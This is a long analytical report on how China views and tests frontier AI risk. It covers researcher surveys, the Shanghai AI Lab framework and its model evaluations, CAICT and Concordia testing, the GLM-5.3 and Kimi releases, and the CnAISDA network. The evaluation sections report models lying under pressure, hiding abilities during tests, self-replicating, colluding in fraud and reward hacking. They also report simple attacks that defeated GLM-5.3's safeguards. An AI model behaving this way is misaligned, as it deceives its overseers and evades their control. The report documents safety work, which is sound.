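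Chinese researchers had less to lose by signing the pause letter than American researchers did. Chinese models were well behind GPT-4 in early 2023, so a pause on anything more powerful would have held back OpenAI while letting Chinese developers catch up. Zeng and Huang may still have been sincere, and Zeng's explanation to a Shanghai newspaper suggests that he was. But their signatures alone are weak evidence that they would accept a pause that stopped Chinese laboratories. Zhang Peng's signature on the October 2025 letter is somewhat better evidence that he would, because he runs a company that develops advanced models.

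Speeches to domestic audiences seem more revealing. Most of the statements that Logogram examined were in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, often from events with only Chinese audiences and no publicity in English, so they are unlikely to have been meant to persuade foreigners that China cares about safety. Zhou, Ng and Tse found warnings in even more domestic settings. In late 2023, Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote about the risk of human extinction in newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's publicity department.

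The argument is convincing but incomplete, because scientists might also want to impress people who aren't foreigners. Warnings about AI can help a laboratory director win funding for safety research or a company sell security products. Logogram suspects that some experts speak up largely to join a global class of visionaries, especially if they came to the subject recently and have little of substance to add.

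Statements published in Chinese also reach foreigners, as Xue must know when he speaks to the People's Daily. Pekingnology presented his interview as useful background for American-Chinese talks planned for September. After Xi called for human control of AI in July 2026, a scientist who said the same was repeating the official line, and Xue praised Xi's "vision and foresight" in the interview. Huang's 2015 article and Fang's 2020 warning are better evidence of personal conviction because they came long before such language was politically useful.

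Another test is whether people say the same things at home and abroad. Zeng does, both in Wenhui Bao and at the Security Council. Zhang Ya-Qin's record is less consistent. In 2023 he helped launch a series of dialogues with foreign scientists, and in their first joint statement the participants called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. In the Chinese debate, he and others suggested between 10 and 20 per cent. Perhaps he thought a third was unrealistic for Chinese companies, or had accepted that figure as a compromise with his foreign colleagues. Either way, the domestic figure is probably closer to what he would ask a company to spend.

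An institution's spending is harder to fake than its leaders' statements. Huang has said that people should invest as much in responding to risks as in development, but Logogram notes that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou's laboratory has one of China's largest safety research groups, which makes his warnings more credible.

Interviews with foreign media are the least representative source, since journalists tend to return to the same few people who speak English and have something striking to say. Journalists can also present one person's work as the view of the whole country. In a TIME profile of Zeng, Henshall (2023) wrote that Zeng had "surveyed the Chinese public" and found 91 per cent in favour of mandatory safety and ethics frameworks. The figure comes from the online questionnaire about the pause letter. Its 566 respondents included many AI specialists.

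Collections of statements have a similar problem. Wasil and Durgin searched Chinese sources for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and chose statements that acknowledged extreme dangers. They say that their method was not systematic and that they did not try to describe the debate about how likely the dangers are. Their collection shows that influential people in China take these risks seriously, but not how many disagree. MIRI's memo has the same limitation. Daniel Fu's article on sceptics has the opposite one, since it can't show how many people take the risks seriously.

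### Surveys of researchers

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the most detailed survey of Chinese views on superhuman AI, which ran from May to July 2021. About 29 per cent of the 1,032 respondents worked in AI. The survey used "strong AI" to mean both AGI and superintelligence. The table compares the whole sample with a group of 63 experts who held honours from BAAI or Chinese scientific societies.

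| View of strong AI | All respondents | Experts with honours |
|---|---|---|
| It poses an existential risk | 68% | 72% |
| People should develop it | 77% | 79% |

If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent of respondents thought strong AI could threaten humanity and still wanted it. The two answers are compatible, as they were for the Tsinghua and Peking students, because respondents were asked whether the risk exists, not how large it is. Respondents who worked in AI were less convinced of the danger than those in other fields.

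Zeng and Sun also suggest that Chinese researchers expect strong AI later than foreign researchers do, but their evidence for this is poor. They report that about 89 per cent of respondents chose one of the dates offered, but these included the open-ended "after 2120", so the figure shows little except that about one in ten chose none of the dates. The sample was also not random, because Zeng and Sun shared the questionnaire openly and through WeChat.

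This survey asked about strong AI, and most respondents wanted people to build it. Daniel Fu cites it as evidence that most Chinese experts view the development of large language models negatively, but it doesn't support that claim.

In their 2023 questionnaire on the pause, CLAI and CAIEG reported separate results for people who worked on large models. This group was the least keen on the pause on systems beyond GPT-4, with 46 per cent opposed and about 24 per cent in favour. However, 81 per cent wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in social services, compared with 93 per cent of other AI researchers. The percentages for people who worked on large models would fit a group of only 70, so a few different answers would have changed them noticeably.

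*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is an international survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents with first degrees from China rated the importance of managing risks from American-Chinese competition over AI at 2.26 on a scale up to 3, compared with 1.59 among those who had studied in Europe. The American score of 1.90 did not differ significantly from the Chinese one.

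More recent evidence is very thin. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including one professor from China. The professor said that when an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving itself, came up on the social network Weibo, people thought it impossible or years away. Chinese AI companies, the professor added, "just want to use AI to make some money". Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative.

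The most recent published survey with separate figures for Chinese AI researchers appears to be the April 2023 one, which predates DeepSeek's rise and the incidents that TC260 described in 2026. The current views of ordinary researchers in Chinese laboratories on frontier risk are unknown.

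## How Chinese laboratories and companies test and limit their models

How Chinese laboratories and companies test and limit their models is better evidence of how seriously they take frontier risks than their leaders' speeches, because testing for dangers costs money and holding a model back reduces sales. The evidence is uneven, though, because state-backed institutes publish long technical reports on models built by others, while companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose about their own.

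### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is probably the most detailed Chinese scheme for judging when a model is too dangerous. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it in 2025 and have since revised it as version 2.0. It has six stages, in which a developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, tests the model, judges the results, reduces the risks and oversees the whole process.

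The thresholds are red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model might help cause such an outcome. To set these lines, the researchers consider the setting in which a model runs, the person or fault that could cause harm, and the abilities the model would need. For example, a model that can break into a hospital's computers poses much less risk if only a few vetted security firms can use it than if anyone with an email address can.

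A model's test results put it in one of three zones, each with its own consequence:

- Green: the developer can release the model normally and keeps monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer strengthens the safeguards and controls how people use the model, for example by checking customers' identities and filtering requests and answers.
- Red: the developer suspends development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

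The framework is voluntary, so its red lines apply only to developers who choose to follow them. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend dangerous AI projects, as AI Safety in China reported in late 2025. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

Yellow-zone safeguards such as identity checks and filters work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers, and most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Concordia therefore wrote a companion framework for open-weight models with Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends stricter thresholds for these models. Under the framework, developers should test the most dangerous version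 that a well-funded group could make from the weights, not just the version they intend to publish. A model in the yellow zone should be released in stages or only to approved users, and one in the red zone should not be released.

Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, though they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The omission is already hard to defend, because a company that discovers its model evades supervision can switch off the model on its own servers but can't recall thousands of downloaded copies.

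### The evaluations of 2025 and 2026

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applies the framework to 18 models. Eight were Chinese, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the rest came from American companies and France's Mistral. Testing ended on 10 July 2025.

| Risk area | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles and carrying out attacks alone | No model crossed the yellow line |
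| Uncontrolled AI research | Feigning agreement with the developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy of itself on another machine, unsupervised | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, or hiding abilities during a test | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
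| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, and help with laboratory procedures | Most models possibly yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, which is mildly reassuring, but some of the results cover less than their names suggest. A good result for uncontrolled AI research means the model didn't pretend to share its developer's goal, which is little evidence of whether it could speed up AI development. On biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models and said they would need to do more detailed work before claiming more.

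Newer models had gradually lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, a less prominent finding that seems more worrying. Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law holds that safety should keep pace with capability. By that standard, developers were already falling short in all three areas, although no model had yet crossed the red lines.

In the second edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, dated 15 February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu, but none came from DeepSeek. The researchers updated five of the seven areas and left collusion and the biological and chemical tests unchanged.

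In hacking puzzles, the models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also rarely recovered from mistakes. Reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than the previous generation. In experiments on deception, a model became dishonest in unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of its training data was flawed. This is a concern for companies that train on text from the internet, since they can hardly check every page.

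Liu and colleagues also tested remedies. One training method cut the effect of manipulation on models' opinions by up to 62 per cent without reducing their general abilities. Reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits they had learned from experience. The overview table in the 2025 edition listed a zone for every test except collusion, but the 2026 table lists none. This makes it harder to see whether the newer models had moved closer to a red line.

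Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing also published its own set of frontier risk tests the same month, in Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *ForesightSafety Bench*. Shanghai AI Lab ran part of its 2025 evaluation with Inspect AI, free testing software from the British government's AI institute.

### CAICT's certificates and anonymous results

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests models with the companies' cooperation. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models, of which nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

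The detailed results are worse than "medium" suggests. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted only 53.7 per cent of the time. ChinAI reports that in a separate CAICT test of how often models invent facts, all 15 models did so in more than 10 per cent of cases.

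CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a hospital choosing a coding assistant generally can't use them to avoid the worst one. In one case described by ChinAI, CAICT wrote only that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model" had tripled under attack. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a test it ran with the financial technology company Ant Group. The test found "sensitive categories" in 6 per cent of the model's reasoning, which CAICT called a new kind of content security risk.

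CAICT may need to offer companies anonymity, because those that expected public embarrassment would probably not take part. For the 2026 round, it invited companies to register their products for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Jeffrey Ding credits this cooperation with industry for CAICT updating its tests more regularly than other Chinese evaluators. The arrangement helps developers fix their models but is much less useful to customers, who can't tell a company that failed from one that never registered, since neither has a certificate.

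The 2026 tests cover coding models, AI agents, smartphones and development platforms, so application risks still get much of the attention. CAICT has noted that foreign evaluators tend to test for frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluators focus on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values.

### Concordia's risk monitor

In late 2025 Concordia launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track whether models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers are becoming more dangerous, which one-off tests don't show. It covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

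For each domain, Concordia combines the results into a Risk Index. Dangerous abilities raise a model's index and effective safeguards lower it, so a very capable model can still have a low index. According to Concordia's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in every domain. In cyber offence, the indices of models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba spiked early and then declined.

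Over the year before the first edition, the highest index on record rose by 17 per cent in chemistry, 31 per cent in cyber offence, 38 per cent in biology and 50 per cent in loss of control. A record can only rise or stay level, so a single careless release pushes it up even if every other developer has improved. The record is a sensible measure of the danger from misuse, since a criminal will look for the least safe model, but it is a poor measure of how the average developer behaves.

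Safeguards against misuse then improved in the first quarter of 2026 while safety from loss of control stagnated, according to a May headline in AI Safety in China. Part of the reason may be that developers already know how to train models to refuse requests. Chinese companies have had particular practice because the content rules require it. But refusals don't help when a model pursues a harmless request in a dangerous way, and developers have no equally practiced way to prevent that.

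In August 2026 Concordia reported that the risk indices had risen "severalfold", a far steeper increase than in the first edition, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests may account for some of the rise, because Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. But other testers also measured growth in hacking ability that summer, which suggests that much of the rise was real.

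### The volume and subjects of safety research

Concordia found in its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. Common subjects included removing dangerous knowledge from trained models, misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing models for self-awareness or a tendency to seek power.

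Newer work follows the industry's move from chatbots to agents. In late 2025, AI Safety in China highlighted papers on safer AI models for protein design and on measuring the risk that agents copy themselves. Its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from 2026, covered the security of agents, AI for science, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

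The number of papers is weak evidence of what companies do in practice, because universities and state laboratories can publish a great deal on deception while companies release models without testing for it. The research also goes out of date quickly. None of seven leading models got past real cyber defences in PACEbench, an earlier version of Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking test, and the researchers concluded in 2025 that AI did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. Less than a year later, Zhipu delayed the release of a model because it was too good at hacking.

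### What companies have promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to define intolerable risks, publish a framework for managing them by the Paris summit in February 2025, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. The framework Zhipu wrote with Concordia came out in November 2026 and gives recommendations for developers in general.

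The December 2024 pledge, coordinated by CAICT's AI Industry Alliance, is broader. Its 17 signatories promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and to attack their own models to find weaknesses. A company can keep all of these promises and still release a dangerous model, because it has not said which test result would make it withhold a model.

DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for frontier risks, but it has not published the results. It has been more open about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly. An October 2026 issue of AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents and reported that ByteDance had created a new safety department. Since ByteDance is one of China's largest AI developers, the department could matter a great deal if it can delay a product, but its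 creation doesn't show whether it has that power.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two releases in 2026 are better evidence, because the companies gave something up. On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. Zhipu explains in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, up from 24.4 for the previous model. Both models have the same base, so the whole gain came from later training, and testing only the base model would have missed it.

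Tse and colleagues describe what followed as a staged release. Zhipu first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu released the weights on 28 August, later than it had announced and no longer under the permissive MIT licence.

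A Concordia researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Zhipu's delay is therefore significant as a precedent, but it looks much weaker as a safety measure. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the model when someone downloads it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu conceded it would have no control over how people modified or used the public weights.

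The training does not seem to have worked well either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple attacks defeated the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that benefits when Chinese models look unsafe, and they compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's models, which withstood the same attacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, independently supports their view of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Zhipu could have published its own figures on the safeguards, but the model card lists only capability scores.

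GLM-5.3 went through the stages that Tse and colleagues recommend for the yellow zone, but was still released publicly with weak protection. Three of the framework's contributors work at Zhipu, which may be why the framework presents the release purely as a good example. The release can no longer be reversed, as the model's download page recorded more than 410,000 downloads in a single month.

Moonshot AI intervened earlier in the process, removing cybersecurity material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the exercises used in later training. When it introduced the model on 24 October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences for open weights, because nobody can reactivate an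 ability that the model never learned.

The filtering had a modest effect. In Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the filtering, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the model still outperformed its predecessor.

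Moonshot said it did not want to publish open weights that would raise the upper limit of cyber capability. This relative standard permits any model no more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, so each company's limit depends on its least careful rival. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

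Moonshot may also have been thinking of regulators. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict automated tools for finding software flaws. But the filtering took place during training, so it must have begun before the proposal appeared. Whatever its motive, Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that AI companies like to advertise, which is stronger evidence of restraint than signing a pledge.

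### What outsiders can check

Open weights make Chinese models unusually easy to examine. A foreign government with enough computing power can test Zhipu's GLM without the company's permission. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), American testers at CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of an American model released four months earlier, and its performance on safeguards and security mixed. CAISI has also run preliminary hacking tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

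UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. These results largely resolve Eric Xu's doubt about whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face frontier risks, since it is only months behind, at least in cybersecurity.

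Outsiders know far less about how a model came to be released. They can test the published Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they can't verify Moonshot's claim about the effect of filtering, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version for comparison. They can't see what Zhipu's security partners reported or whether anyone argued for a longer delay. They also can't tell whether DeepSeek's evaluations are thorough or perfunctory.

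The Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, tries to grade companies' practices from outside in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents and partly from a questionnaire. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Neither did the American company xAI or France's Mistral. A grade based on public documents will underrate a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing.

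Chinese regulation does little to fill this gap. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, has explained that the rules for frontier AI don't require companies to regularly attack their own models to find dangers. In an interview discussed in ChinAI, she said the system depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on "timely reporting to the government". The public may never learn of the dangerous results that companies report.

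## China's network in place of an AI safety institute

When a Chinese company reports a dangerous test result to its government, foreign governments are no more likely to hear about it than the Chinese public. To find out, they would need a contact in China. In most countries with advanced AI, that contact would be the AI safety institute. China instead has the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight existing organisations that calls itself the equivalent of the foreign institutes.

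### What the foreign institutes do

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The British one set out to test advanced models, do research and help with standards. Singer and colleagues give the example of testing whether a language model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. The institute's researchers also work on "safety cases", a developer's structured arguments that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

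In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States held the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) offers three possible reasons. Chinese officials may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The lack of a counterpart institute helped keep China out of some of the technical work.

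Suppose British testers find that a newly published Chinese model gives criminals usable help with cyberattacks. They could write to the developer, which has little reason to welcome the news, or send a message through an embassy, where it might wait for weeks. A Chinese AI safety institute would have staff who understand the test, can repeat it and know which ministry to tell. Chinese testers who found a flaw in an American model would need a similar contact in the United States.

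### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

Singer and colleagues base their June 2025 study of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They credit CnAISDA's creation to a small group of well-connected advisers, above all Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, who had been discussing frontier risks with foreign colleagues for years. When Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes, the advisers could cite them as a model.

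The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute first came up prominently in public at BAAI's conference in June 2024. Comments by Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, prompted several Chinese panellists to speak enthusiastically about it. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for an oversight system for AI *anquan*, which some observers took as a hint that an institute was coming.

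Several groups then tried to become that institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, a similarly named group started in Shanghai in July, and Zeng's Beijing-AISI followed in September. Websites also appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In a speech at the United Nations that September, Zeng showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", almost exactly CnAISDA's Chinese name. There was no official announcement for months afterward.

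Canada, France and India had each divided the work among several existing organisations instead of founding a new one. This approach let Beijing avoid choosing one organisation over the others. Singer and colleagues think this is a large part of why China chose a network, and that it also left the party free to decide later who should do what.

Fu gave a more diplomatic explanation in Paris on 10 February 2025, when asked why China had no AI safety institute. According to CISS, she said that many government departments, institutions and companies in China already work on AI safety, and that a network would let all of them take part, share knowledge, build their abilities and join international dialogue.

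The two explanations are compatible, since a government that didn't want to choose might well say "everyone can take part". But the list of members didn't include Beijing-AISI or the Shanghai group, although Zeng is involved through his post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The published lists don't include any of the model companies either.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA held its first event the next day, alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. More than 60 experts attended, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account by I-AIIG, Xue's institute at Tsinghua. Xue, who chaired the meeting, said CnAISDA would represent China in dialogue with safety institutes around the world. Besides safety, the programme covered subjects such as AI in Chinese farming and health care.

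The organisers also presented a six-point initiative on international cooperation. They wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI risk, but proposed an active role for the safety institutes in discussing common dangers and sharing good practice. Singer and colleagues consider the institutes' role significant because China usually prefers to work through the UN.

The initiative's English text is stronger than its Chinese text on one important point. The English proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese proposes only early warnings about such systems. A threshold is more demanding because people have to agree on it in advance.

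Both versions also call for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading, which is hard to combine with open weights. Yet Fu defended open models that same week in a discussion with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*. She argued that openness helps people find and fix flaws, and that some large companies' completely opaque models are more worrying.

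Even the association's name depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. The Chinese name also calls the body a "network" (*wangluo*, 网络), which describes it better than "association".

### Members, leaders and money

The eight members are of several kinds:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
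- Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute led by Yao.
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), two think tanks under the industry ministry.

CCID is the surprise on this list because it has done little international work on AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and provides services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to provide administrative support, or to speak for industrial development among the many people concerned with safety.

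CnAISDA did not name a director at its launch. Its website listed ten experts without explaining their roles, and gave a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Fu was not listed on the site in mid-2025, even though she was the association's main public spokesperson.

Both she and Xue's institute said that the government supported CnAISDA, but no official confirmed this until July 2025. That month, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said publicly that several institutions had set up the network with government support. He did not say what that support was. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the NDRC might be the agency behind CnAISDA, and Huo's statement makes this more likely.

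It doesn't seem to have included much money. In October 2025, the same Carnegie researchers reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website. In July 2026, its organisers still described it as a network that brings together its members' resources.

### Comparison with the British institute

| | British institute | CnAISDA |
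|---|---|---|
| Legal form | New body inside the government | Network of existing institutions, with unspecified government support |
| Resources | £50 million a year and over 100 staff at the start | No separate budget or staff as of October 2025 |
| Testing before release | Tests advanced models through their developers | Does no testing itself; some members test models |
| Commitments | Staff work for the government | Claims to represent China, but has no known power to commit it |
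| Results | Publishes its own evaluations | Members publish, or withhold, their own |

The most important difference is access to models before their release. Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the skills to test them, because it builds large models itself. But in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of field reports for the Asia Society, Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. He also found little evidence that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory would be judging its own competitors, which gives them a good reason to refuse access. CAICT depends on companies signing up for its tests.

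Neither body can sign a treaty. But a British official who offers to repeat a test can use the government's own staff and computers, while a professor speaking for CnAISDA would first have to persuade a member institution to do the work. The professor could still help the British testers with the dangerous Chinese model, because someone at Tsinghua probably knows the right person to call at the company or the ministry. The outcome would then depend on people outside the network.

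### The plenary of 2025 and the closed session of 2026

CnAISDA's most visible event so far was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. The speakers included Yao, Xue, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Given CAICT's role in testing, his warning probably mattered more in China than those of the foreign guests.

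The session also produced a new version of the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. Signatories now promised to take part in international dialogue on safety, prevent risks in "frontier fields" and do more to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. The drafters did not define the frontier risks, and they removed references to AI agents and robots.

Accounts differ on who signed the new version. Concordia AI counted the original 17 companies and five additional ones on CAICT's website, but the Carnegie researchers wrote that some important companies, including DeepSeek, were absent from the second round. Perhaps the website carried over the earlier signatures. The difference matters because a promise to prevent frontier risks is worth much less without one of the country's leading developers.

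CnAISDA's known activities in 2026 were smaller. In March its experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign organisation that works on international cooperation. I-AIIG (2026) reports that the forum's representatives presented research on how countries could design agreements on extreme AI risks and check that others were keeping them.

On 18 July 2026, the day after Xi's speech in Shanghai, CnAISDA held a closed evening session on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his team's progress on automated safety testing. The other talks covered safety benchmarks and a "maturity model" for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety. Participants discussed how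 countries might recognise each other's standards and what role safety institutes should play, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

A closed session may be more useful than a plenary because officials can ask awkward questions without an audience. The organisers announced no joint tests or agreements.

Foreigners have other ways to reach Chinese experts besides CnAISDA. Singapore worked directly with BAAI on adversarial testing, and the British institute had contacted Chinese organisations before CnAISDA existed. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). The World Internet Conference (2026), a separate body, is planning its own annual reports on frontier AI safety. Of these contacts,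 only CnAISDA claims to represent China to the foreign institutes.

Contact with Americans is harder. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Conversation is still legal, but it is unclear when a technical discussion becomes a transfer of technology, so a cautious American laboratory may avoid talking at all.

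### A diplomatic front or a voice at home

Several facts suggest that CnAISDA is mainly a diplomatic front. Its members launched it abroad, gave it a website only in English and described its job as talking to foreigners. The party leadership had called for a system to supervise AI safety, but the Carnegie researchers describe CnAISDA as "more of an engagement platform". They think the government supported it largely because China wanted to take part in international discussions.

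Accounts that Alvin Graylin heard in Shanghai in July 2026 also support this view. People close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information. He found that most leading Chinese developers treated safety as a compliance matter, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Even within the network, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low priority in its 2025 ranking of risks.

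Triolo left the same conference with a more favourable impression. He thinks foreigners may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because China also governs semiconductors and biotechnology through overlapping bodies. He says Shanghai AI Laboratory is building the tools for testing models, while researchers in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to fit them into national and international rules. A network with no staff could still be valuable if it helped these groups work together.

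The network's leading figures have access to power. Xue advises the State Council, Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, and Zhou Bowen has chaired a TC260 working group. Singer and colleagues suggest that the network may already have influenced the leadership. They point to the official summary of an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI, which called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

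The expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not one of CnAISDA's eight members. Zheng seems to share the group's concerns, since he warned at the 2025 conference that self-improving AI could go beyond human control. The briefing suggests that worry about frontier AI had reached the leadership, but not that CnAISDA was responsible.

Xue was also influential long before the network existed. In 2021 he chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep it always under human control. He and his colleagues would probably have been heard in 2026 even without CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues accept much of this, and expect the association's effects to come through its members. On present evidence, CnAISDA looks like a diplomatic front run by people who are influential for other reasons. It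 may still help them, because an officially supported role makes it easier to invite foreigners and pass on what they say.

Singer and colleagues proposed the 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of the network's influence within China. The conference gave only weak evidence of that influence. Premier Li Qiang mostly repeated his message from the year before. The conference published a plan for global AI governance that included shared platforms for safety testing, but no government body publicly took responsibility for carrying it out.

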